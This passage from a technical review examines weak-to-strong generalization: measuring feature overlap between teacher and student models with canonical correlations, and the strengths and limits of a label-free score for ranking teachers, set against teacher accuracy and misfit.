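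Dong and colleagues also compare ResNet50 with ResNet152, which has the same width, and find slightly better students with ResNet50. They attribute this to its smaller overlap, 301 against 340 for ResNet152. But the overlap estimates differ only because $d_w$ differs, at 522 for ResNet50 and 589 for ResNet152. On ColoredMNIST, choosing teachers of similar intrinsic dimension removed this confound, but the teachers' widths still differed fourfold.

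On SST-2, the estimated ratio falls steadily from the smallest BERT teacher to the largest. Larger models usually make better teachers, so teacher accuracy is again an alternative explanation. None of this is evidence against the variance theorem, because the true overlaps are unknown and might predict the gains well.

### Measuring overlap on the same inputs

Two models do not need a common coordinate system if we run both on the same inputs and compare how their features vary together. Canonical correlation analysis, a standard statistical method, does exactly this:

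1. Run both models on the same $N$ inputs and keep the leading $d_s$ and $d_w$ directions of their centred features.
2. Find the weighted sum of the student's features and the weighted sum of the teacher's that have the highest correlation with each other.
3. Repeat with new weighted sums that are uncorrelated with all earlier ones, until the model with fewer dimensions runs out.
4. Square the correlations and add them up.

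In the theory, this total equals the overlap. Both models' features are linear functions of a common vector $z$, whose entries are uncorrelated and have variance 1. A unit vector $u$ in the student's subspace gives the quantity $u\cdot z$, and a unit vector $v$ in the teacher's subspace gives $v\cdot z$. The correlation between these two quantities is $u\cdot v$, the cosine of the angle between $u$ and $v$. We can therefore find the cosines from data without knowing $z$.

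In Xue and colleagues' worked example, the student's main feature is the label $y$ and the teacher's is $\sqrt{0.6}\,y + \sqrt{0.4}\,\zeta$. Their correlation is $\sqrt{0.6}$, so the overlap of the principal features is 0.6. A random matrix cannot recover this number because it does not contain information about how the two features' values are paired.

Canonical correlations have a chance level of their own. With a limited number of inputs, some weighted sums will correlate by accident. For unrelated features, the expected total is about

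$$\frac{d_s\,d_w}{N}$$

where the divisor is now the number of inputs instead of the number of features. For CLIP and ResNet50 on all 23,708 UTKFace photographs, this is about 10, a small correction when the maximum overlap is 443. With only 500 photographs, the teacher's 522 dimensions could fit any pattern at all, so all 443 correlations would equal 1 even if the models had nothing in common.

The correction matters much more when the dimensions run into the thousands. SST-2, as Dong and colleagues prepared it, has 67,349 phrases. With 700 dimensions for Electra and 8,500 for the second-smallest BERT model, unrelated features would produce a total of about 88, so an uncorrected total of 90 would be almost no evidence of overlap.

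Subtracting the chance value works well when the true overlap is small or $N$ is very large. Otherwise it corrects too much, because dimensions that the models share cannot also match by accident. With $d_s = 100$, $d_w = 200$, 90 dimensions shared exactly and 2,000 inputs, the expected total is about 90.6. Subtracting the full chance value of 10 would give 80.6, well below the true 90. More inputs reduce this error. Finding the weighted sums on one half of the data and measuring their correlations on the other half avoids much of the accidental matching.

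A useful control is to shuffle the inputs for one model and calculate the total again. This destroys any real relation between the two models' features but keeps the dimensions and the number of inputs, so the average over several shuffles estimates the chance level. A valid measure must fall to that level after shuffling. The random-matrix estimate fails this test because shuffling leaves it unchanged.

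Canonical correlations still require a cutoff, since they give every retained direction equal weight, however little it varies. The ridge version of the theory suggests a measure without one. Dong and colleagues describe representation similarity there by $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_s\Sigma_w)$, which multiplies the two covariance matrices and adds up the diagonal. Under the theory's assumptions, this equals the sum of the squared covariances between every student feature and every teacher feature, which is easy to calculate from shared inputs without common coordinates. Directions with little variance contribute little to the sum, so they needn't be discarded. This measure also has a chance level, which shuffling can estimate.

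The variance theorem also implies a test that doesn't require estimating the subspaces. The teacher's output layer is trained on $n$ random labels and the student is trained on the teacher's predictions, so everything the student learns is noise inherited from the teacher. The student's average squared prediction on its $N$ training inputs, divided by the teacher's on the same inputs, should be close to $D/d_w$, where $D$ measures, in dimensions, how much of the teacher's noise the student keeps. This ratio is about $d_s/N$ if the two models' features are unrelated and 1 if the student's features contain the teacher's. The test needs several draws of random labels but no true labels.

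Either approach would allow a fairer experiment on UTKFace, comparing teachers of equal width, similar dimension and similar accuracy but different measured overlaps. Canonical correlation analysis also identifies the shared directions as well as the total overlap. With some true labels, researchers could then check whether the answer depends on those directions or they mainly pass on noise.

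## Can performance be predicted from representations without labels?

Xue and colleagues turn the label-free factors of their theorem, $P_s$ and $P_w$, into a score that ranks possible teachers for a given student before any fine-tuning. Computing it requires only the pretrained models and unlabelled inputs. The rankings in their experiments were usually good. But they chose some of the score's settings using labelled results, and they did not check whether the teachers' own accuracy would have predicted the students' errors just as well.

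### Taking the worst case over all labels

The theorem puts PredGap at about $\lVert P_s(I-P_w)y\rVert^2$. Without knowing the true labels $y$, we can still calculate how large this could get. The operator norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector, so

$$\text{PredGap} \lesssim C\,\lVert P_s(I-P_w)\rVert_{\text{op}}^2$$

Here $C$ is the average squared label. It is the same for every teacher on a given dataset, so the ranking depends only on the norm, a number between 0 and 1. If the norm is near 0, the student will be close to the strong ceiling whatever the labels are. If it is near 1, the student will fall well short for some labels, but those may not be the labels of interest.

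In the worked example with $\eta = 0.6$, the norm is $\sqrt{0.4}$, or 0.63, and $C$ is 1, so the bound is 0.40. The actual gap is 0.16. The gap would reach 0.40 only if the labels were proportional to the teacher's error, $0.4y - 0.49\zeta$. Such labels are uncorrelated with the teacher's feature, so the teacher would learn nothing from them.

A second bound treats the part of the labels that the strong model cannot fit separately:

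$$\text{PredGap} \lesssim \Big(\sqrt{C}\,\lVert P_s(I-P_w)P_s\rVert_{\text{op}} + \sqrt{\text{ceiling's error}}\Big)^2$$

In the example, this norm is 0.4 and the ceiling's error is 0, so the bound is exactly 0.16. In real models, the two norms predicted the students' errors about equally well. Xue and colleagues find this notable because the norms are derived differently. But for unscaled projections the second norm is always the square of the first, so both must rank the teachers identically. Scaling weakens this link only partly, so the second set of results adds little evidence.

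### Computing the score for real models

The procedure needs no labels:

1. Run both pretrained models on the same $N$ inputs and record their features.
2. Keep only the high-variance part of each model's features. Xue and colleagues discard every principal direction whose variance is less than $\alpha$ times the largest. If the variances are 4, 1, 0.5 and 0.2 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the cutoff is 0.4 and three directions remain.
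3. Calculate each model's $N \times N$ kernel matrix $K$ from the remaining features.
4. Choose an effective regularisation $\beta_{\text{eff}}$ for each model and use it in place of $\beta + \gamma$ to calculate the scaled projection $P$.
5. Multiply $P_s$ by $I - P_w$ and find the operator norm of the product.

The effective regularisation, $\beta_{\text{eff}}$, is also meant to account for early stopping and other features of training that limit how closely a model fits its labels, so nobody can determine its value from the training set-up. In one experiment, the student's output layer had an explicit weight penalty of 0.1 and the teachers' output layers had none, but Xue and colleagues set $\beta_{\text{eff}}$ to 0.1 for all the models.

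To limit the number of choices, all teachers in an experiment share one $\alpha$ and one $\beta_{\text{eff}}$. The student has its own pair, which makes four settings in total.

### Why the scaling matters

Without the scaling, the score would often be useless. The norm would equal the sine of the largest angle between any direction in the student's principal subspace and the teacher's subspace. If the student has even one more principal dimension than the teacher, some student direction must be perpendicular to the teacher's subspace, so the norm is 1. A teacher missing one of the student's 100 directions would then score the same as a teacher missing all of them. Any teacher with as many independent features as there are inputs would get the best possible score, 0, even if its features were random.

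The scaling gives strong directions more weight than faint ones. Suppose the student has two perpendicular patterns, one with an average square of 1 and one with 0.1, while each of the teacher's patterns has an average square of 1. If $\beta_{\text{eff}}$ is 0.1 for both models, the student's scaling factors are 0.91 and 0.5. The last two columns give the student's squared error when the true answer follows one of the two patterns, on a scale where always predicting zero scores 1.

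| Patterns the teacher has | Unscaled norm | Scaled norm | Error if the answer is the strong pattern | Error if the answer is the faint pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong only | 1 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| Faint only | 1 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Both | 0 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.30 |

The unscaled norm cannot distinguish between the first two teachers. Ranking by the scaled norm puts the teacher with the strong pattern first, which is correct only if the answer depends on that pattern rather than the faint one.

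The cutoffs also affect the score. For one group of models, Xue and colleagues kept the student's directions down to 5% of its largest variance, but kept the teachers' down to 0.1% and gave the teachers a hundredth of the regularisation. With these settings, the score mostly measures whether the teacher represents the student's few strongest directions even faintly.

Averaging over all possible labels, instead of taking the worst, would also remove the labels. For unscaled projections, the average gap is proportional to $d_s - d_{sw}$, the number of dimensions of the student's subspace that the teacher's does not cover, so every missing direction would count. Xue and colleagues tested only the two worst-case norms.

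### Three experiments

Each experiment used one student and many teachers.

| | Molecules | Moral judgements | General language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | MolBERT | NV-Embed-v2 | Qwen-7B |
| Teachers | 150 small transformers | 22 embedding models | 28 smaller language models |
| Datasets | ESOL, FreeSolv, Lipop | Justice, Commonsense | SciQ, Amazon Polarity, Cosmos QA |
| Weights that training changed | Output layer | Output layer | All |
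| Features for the score | Last-layer embeddings | Last-layer embeddings | Internal activations |

The molecular experiment is the closest to the theory. The models predict physical properties of molecules from fixed features and are trained with squared error. MolBERT is a language-model-style network trained for 100 passes over a large collection of molecules. The teachers were trained on the same collection but have only two layers. They come in three widths, with training ranging from 1 to 50 passes at each width.

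In the second experiment, the models judge short texts about everyday ethics. An embedding model turns a text into a single list of numbers. NV-Embed-v2 led a public ranking of such models at the time. The teachers ranged from small modern embedding models down to simple averages of word vectors, which ignore word order.

The third experiment follows the setup of Burns and colleagues. The tasks are science exam questions, the sentiment of product reviews, and reading comprehension that requires common sense. Fine-tuning changes all the weights, so the models have no fixed features, and Xue and colleagues instead used the activations inside the pretrained models, normalized layer by layer. Last-layer embeddings gave worse results, probably because of how the layers interact during fine-tuning.

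Finding the principal directions of so many activations would take a lot of computation, so for these models they kept the individual activations with the highest variance. This shortcut can miss important directions. For example, 100 activations that always rise and fall together, each with a variance of 0.01, form a direction with a variance of 1. If the largest variance of any individual activation were 1 and $\alpha$ were 0.02, the shortcut would discard all 100.

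On all eight datasets, teachers with lower scores generally produced more accurate students. Xue and colleagues describe the correlations as strong, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. The Qwen-7B results are well outside what the theory covers, since it assumes fixed features and squared error.

The score also captured differences that size did not. Some molecular teachers of width 64 produced better students than some of width 128, probably because they had more pretraining. Among the smaller language models, the score predicted the students' errors well, but neither the number of activations nor the number of principal dimensions did. Xue and colleagues made this comparison only for models with up to 8,000 or 10,000 activations, depending on the dataset, so it does not show that size is a poor predictor over the full range.

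The 150 molecular teachers provide less evidence than 150 independent models would. They come from 50 stages of pretraining at each of three widths, and neighbouring stages probably have very similar features. Longer pretraining also tends to improve features, so many other measures of quality would rise as pretraining continues.

### Did the settings depend on labelled results?

For the language models, the predictions depended on labels. Xue and colleagues tried two values of $\alpha$ and seven values of $\beta_{\text{eff}}$ for each model, which makes 98 combinations, and reported the best result for each dataset. Finding the best combination requires the students' test errors, and therefore true labels. They also chose activations over last-layer embeddings after seeing which worked better.

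But the tuning does not explain the whole correlation. The worst of the 98 combinations still gave a rank correlation of about 0.6 on all three datasets. If the 28 teachers were independent, a correlation of 0.6 would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.8, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger because many of the teachers are related. For instance, seven belong to the LaMini family.

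This objection applies least to the molecular experiment, because all four settings were 0.1 on every dataset. For the embedding models, Xue and colleagues used the same settings on both datasets but did not explain how they chose them. When they later varied the settings, some combinations gave clearly weaker correlations.

They also checked whether tuned settings carry over to other teachers by splitting the 22 embedding models at random into two halves, choosing the settings on one half and measuring the correlation on the other. Over 20 splits, the correlation averaged 0.885 on Justice (standard deviation 0.16) and 0.67 on Commonsense (standard deviation 0.20). Because a correlation cannot exceed 1, the average and spread on Justice mean that at least one split scored below 0.7.

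Xue and colleagues argue that a small number of labels should be enough for tuning. That is plausible, but tuning also requires several trained students, which the score was supposed to make unnecessary. Both halves of each split also covered the same task, whereas a task with no true labels needs settings that carry over from other tasks. The experiments offer only limited support for that. The molecular settings worked on three similar tasks, and one group of settings worked on two ethics tasks, but they tuned the language-model settings separately for each dataset.

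### Would the teacher's accuracy predict as well?

Each experiment uses the same student model throughout, so the strong ceiling is fixed and differences between the trained students come from their teachers. A more accurate teacher should usually produce a more accurate student. Teacher accuracy is therefore the obvious predictor to compare with the score, but Xue and colleagues compare the score only with measures of size.

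The theory itself suggests that accuracy should do well. The vector $(I-P_w)y$ is approximately the teacher's error, and $P_s$ never lengthens a vector, so

$$\text{PredGap} \lesssim \text{teacher's error}$$

This is another upper bound on the same quantity. It uses the actual labels but does not depend on which errors the student can express, whereas the score depends on the student but is computed for the worst possible labels. In the worked example, the two bounds are equal for every value of $\eta$, so they would rank a series of such teachers identically.

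A high correlation alone doesn't show whether the score adds anything beyond the teacher's error. Suppose the student's error correlates at 0.8 with the score and at 0.9 with the teacher's error, and the score and the teacher's error correlate at 0.85. Controlling for the teacher's error reduces the score's correlation with the student's error to about 0.15. The correlation that Goel and colleagues found for output similarity shrank similarly. Xue and colleagues already had trained teachers and test labels, so this check would need no further training.

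The teacher's accuracy is not always a good guide either. Suppose a student's features can represent the true answer exactly, using two equally strong patterns. One teacher has only one of these patterns and so misses 30% of the variance of the answer. Its error and its student's error are both 0.30. The second teacher, from the worked example, has an error of 0.40, but its student drops the noise and has an error of only 0.16. Choosing the more accurate teacher would therefore give the worse student. The score would not help, because with little regularisation it is close to 1 for both teachers.

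Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, study this problem in general. They define a teacher's value by the errors that remain after the student has learned from it. In one example, the teachers' average error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The difference depends on whether the largest errors lie in directions the student can represent. In a simulation, the rank correlation between teachers' accuracy and their value was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly over all directions, and 0.34 when they had more structure. All their experiments used synthetic data, and they leave open how often accuracy is a misleading measure of value in practice.

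In theory, the separation can be even larger. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies cases where the student's error falls with more data at the best possible rate even though the teacher's error does not fall at all.

The score has one practical advantage over accuracy. Comparing 28 teachers by accuracy requires fine-tuning all 28, but once its settings are fixed, the score requires only the pretrained models and some unlabelled inputs.

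### One score for every task

The score does not depend on the labels, so it ranks teachers the same way for every task on the same inputs. Given a set of film reviews, the ranking would be the same for predicting whether the reviewer liked the film, whether the film is a comedy, and how old the reviewer is. But one teacher may be much better at the first task and another at the third. Similarly, in the two-pattern example above, which of the first two teachers is better depends on which pattern the answer follows.

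Each of the eight datasets had its own inputs and one set of labels, so the experiments did not test this limitation. The correlations suggest that the answers in these tasks depend largely on directions that are strong in good pretrained models. That may be common, but it is a property of the tasks that the theorem does not guarantee. A stricter test would use one set of inputs with several unrelated sets of labels and check how well a single ranking fits all of them.

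Xue and colleagues suggest computing the score from features related to a particular topic, such as the directions in a model's activations that correspond to honesty. This would let the ranking differ between topics. However, it would require first finding the relevant directions in both models, which may require labelled examples.

The score also leaves out several things that affect the student's error:

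- It does not depend on how many true labels the teacher learned from or how noisy they were. A teacher trained on 200 labels gets the same score as the same model trained on 20,000, unless someone adjusts $\beta_{\text{eff}}$.
- It uses only the student's inputs, so it cannot detect that the teacher learned from a different mix of examples. Liu and colleagues found that such differences can remove the gain.
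- It ranks teachers for one student. The experiments do not show whether scores for different students are comparable.

A good score also does not mean that the student will outperform its teacher, because the score only limits how far the student can fall short of the strong ceiling. Xue and colleagues write in a lay summary that their quantity determines how much performance gain is possible, but the gain also depends on the teacher's error.

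### What unlabelled data cannot determine

Li and Cai prove that no method can always determine from unlabelled data whether a student will beat its teacher, or which teacher is best, even with unlimited inputs and any number of trained students. These limits therefore do not come only from the choice of a worst-case norm.

Their proof uses three independent coin flips, $u$, $z$ and $v$, each equal to 1 or −1. The student can represent $u$ and $z$ but not $v$. One teacher predicts $2u+z+v$ and the other predicts $-2u+z-v$. The students drop the last term and learn $2u+z$ and $-2u+z$. The true answer is either $\frac12u+v$ or exactly the negative of that. The inputs, the teachers' predictions and the students' predictions are the same in both cases, but the errors are not:

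| True answer | First teacher | Its student | Second teacher | Its student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\frac12u+v$ | 3.25 | 4.25 | 11.25 | 8.25 |
| $-\frac12u-v$ | 11.25 | 8.25 | 3.25 | 4.25 |

Any rule that picks a teacher without labels must pick the same one in both cases, and it will be wrong in one of them. All of these models do worse than always predicting zero, which would have an error of only 1.25. The argument still holds, because it requires only that part of the true answer cannot be inferred from the unlabelled data.

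The table also shows that the student with the largest gain need not be the most accurate. In the first row, the second student improves on its teacher by 3 while the first student is worse than its teacher by 1, yet the first student is still much more accurate than the second.

The score requires the teacher's features, which provide more information than this example allows. If the teacher is trained by least squares on plenty of data, its predictions reveal the part of the true answer that its features can express. But PredGap depends on the part that the student's features can express and the teacher's cannot. The teacher's predictions contain no information about that part, so a label-free method must make an assumption about it.

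### What misfit adds

Misfit, the student's disagreement with its teacher, also requires no true labels, but we can measure it only after training the student. For a student fitted by least squares with unlimited pseudo-labels, the results of Li and Cai give

$$\text{gain} = \text{misfit} - 2 \times \text{average of (true answer} \times \text{dropped part)}$$

The gain here is the teacher's error minus the student's, and the dropped part is the teacher's prediction minus the student's. The last term is zero if the student can represent the true answer exactly, but otherwise it can be large. In the coin-flip example, the misfit is 1 for both teachers in both cases, while the gain is −1 or 3.

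Charikar and colleagues showed the problem by swapping the two models' roles, so that the model with better features became the teacher. Misfit then tracked how much accuracy the student lost. The same reversal occurred without a swap when the models had few examples to learn features from, because the larger model then had worse features. To interpret misfit, we therefore need to know which model has better features for the task, and we can't reliably infer that from model size.

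Even when misfit equals the gain, we can't rank the students by misfit alone, because a large gain may only reflect a bad teacher. We also need the teachers' errors, and measuring those requires true labels.

| Predictor | Needs a fine-tuned teacher | Needs a trained student | Needs true labels | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm of $P_s(I-P_w)$ | No | No | Only to tune the settings | Ranking of teachers by student error |
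| Teacher's accuracy | Yes | No | Yes | Ranking of teachers by student error |
| Misfit | Yes | Yes | No | Gain over the teacher |
| Teacher's error minus misfit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Student's error |

Fine-tuning a teacher already requires some true labels, so the need for them is less of an obstacle than it may seem. Li and Cai calculate how many more would be enough to choose a good weighted mixture of teachers. If the labels are 1 and −1 and there are $m$ teachers, the expected error exceeds that of the best mixture by at most $(m-1)/n$, where $n$ is now the number of extra labels. Lowering this bound to 0.01 takes 100 extra labels with two teachers and 2,100 with 22. The number of labels needed does not depend on how many features the student has. The result assumes a trained student for every teacher and enough unlabelled data to measure the models' predictions precisely.

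### Predicting from the data instead of the models

The composition of the data can also affect the gain. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) studies overlap density, the share of examples that contain both an easy pattern, which the teacher can use, and a hard pattern, which only the student can use. The teacher uses the easy pattern to label these examples correctly, and the student can learn from the labels how the hard pattern relates to the answer. The student can then handle examples that contain only the hard pattern.

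Overlap density counts examples that contain both kinds of pattern, while the overlap $d_{sw}$ compares directions in two models' feature spaces. Two models could use unrelated features, with $d_{sw}$ close to zero, even if nearly every example contained both kinds of pattern. In the car example, most photographs show both the logo and the bodywork, but one model could use only the logo and the other only the bodywork.

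Other methods make predictions about individual pseudo-labels. In *Trust Functions*, the student trains only on the examples whose pseudo-labels an estimator rates as most trustworthy. The estimator needs examples with true labels to learn from, but its estimates depend on the task, whereas the norm of $P_s(I-P_w)$ would be the same for any labels on those inputs.
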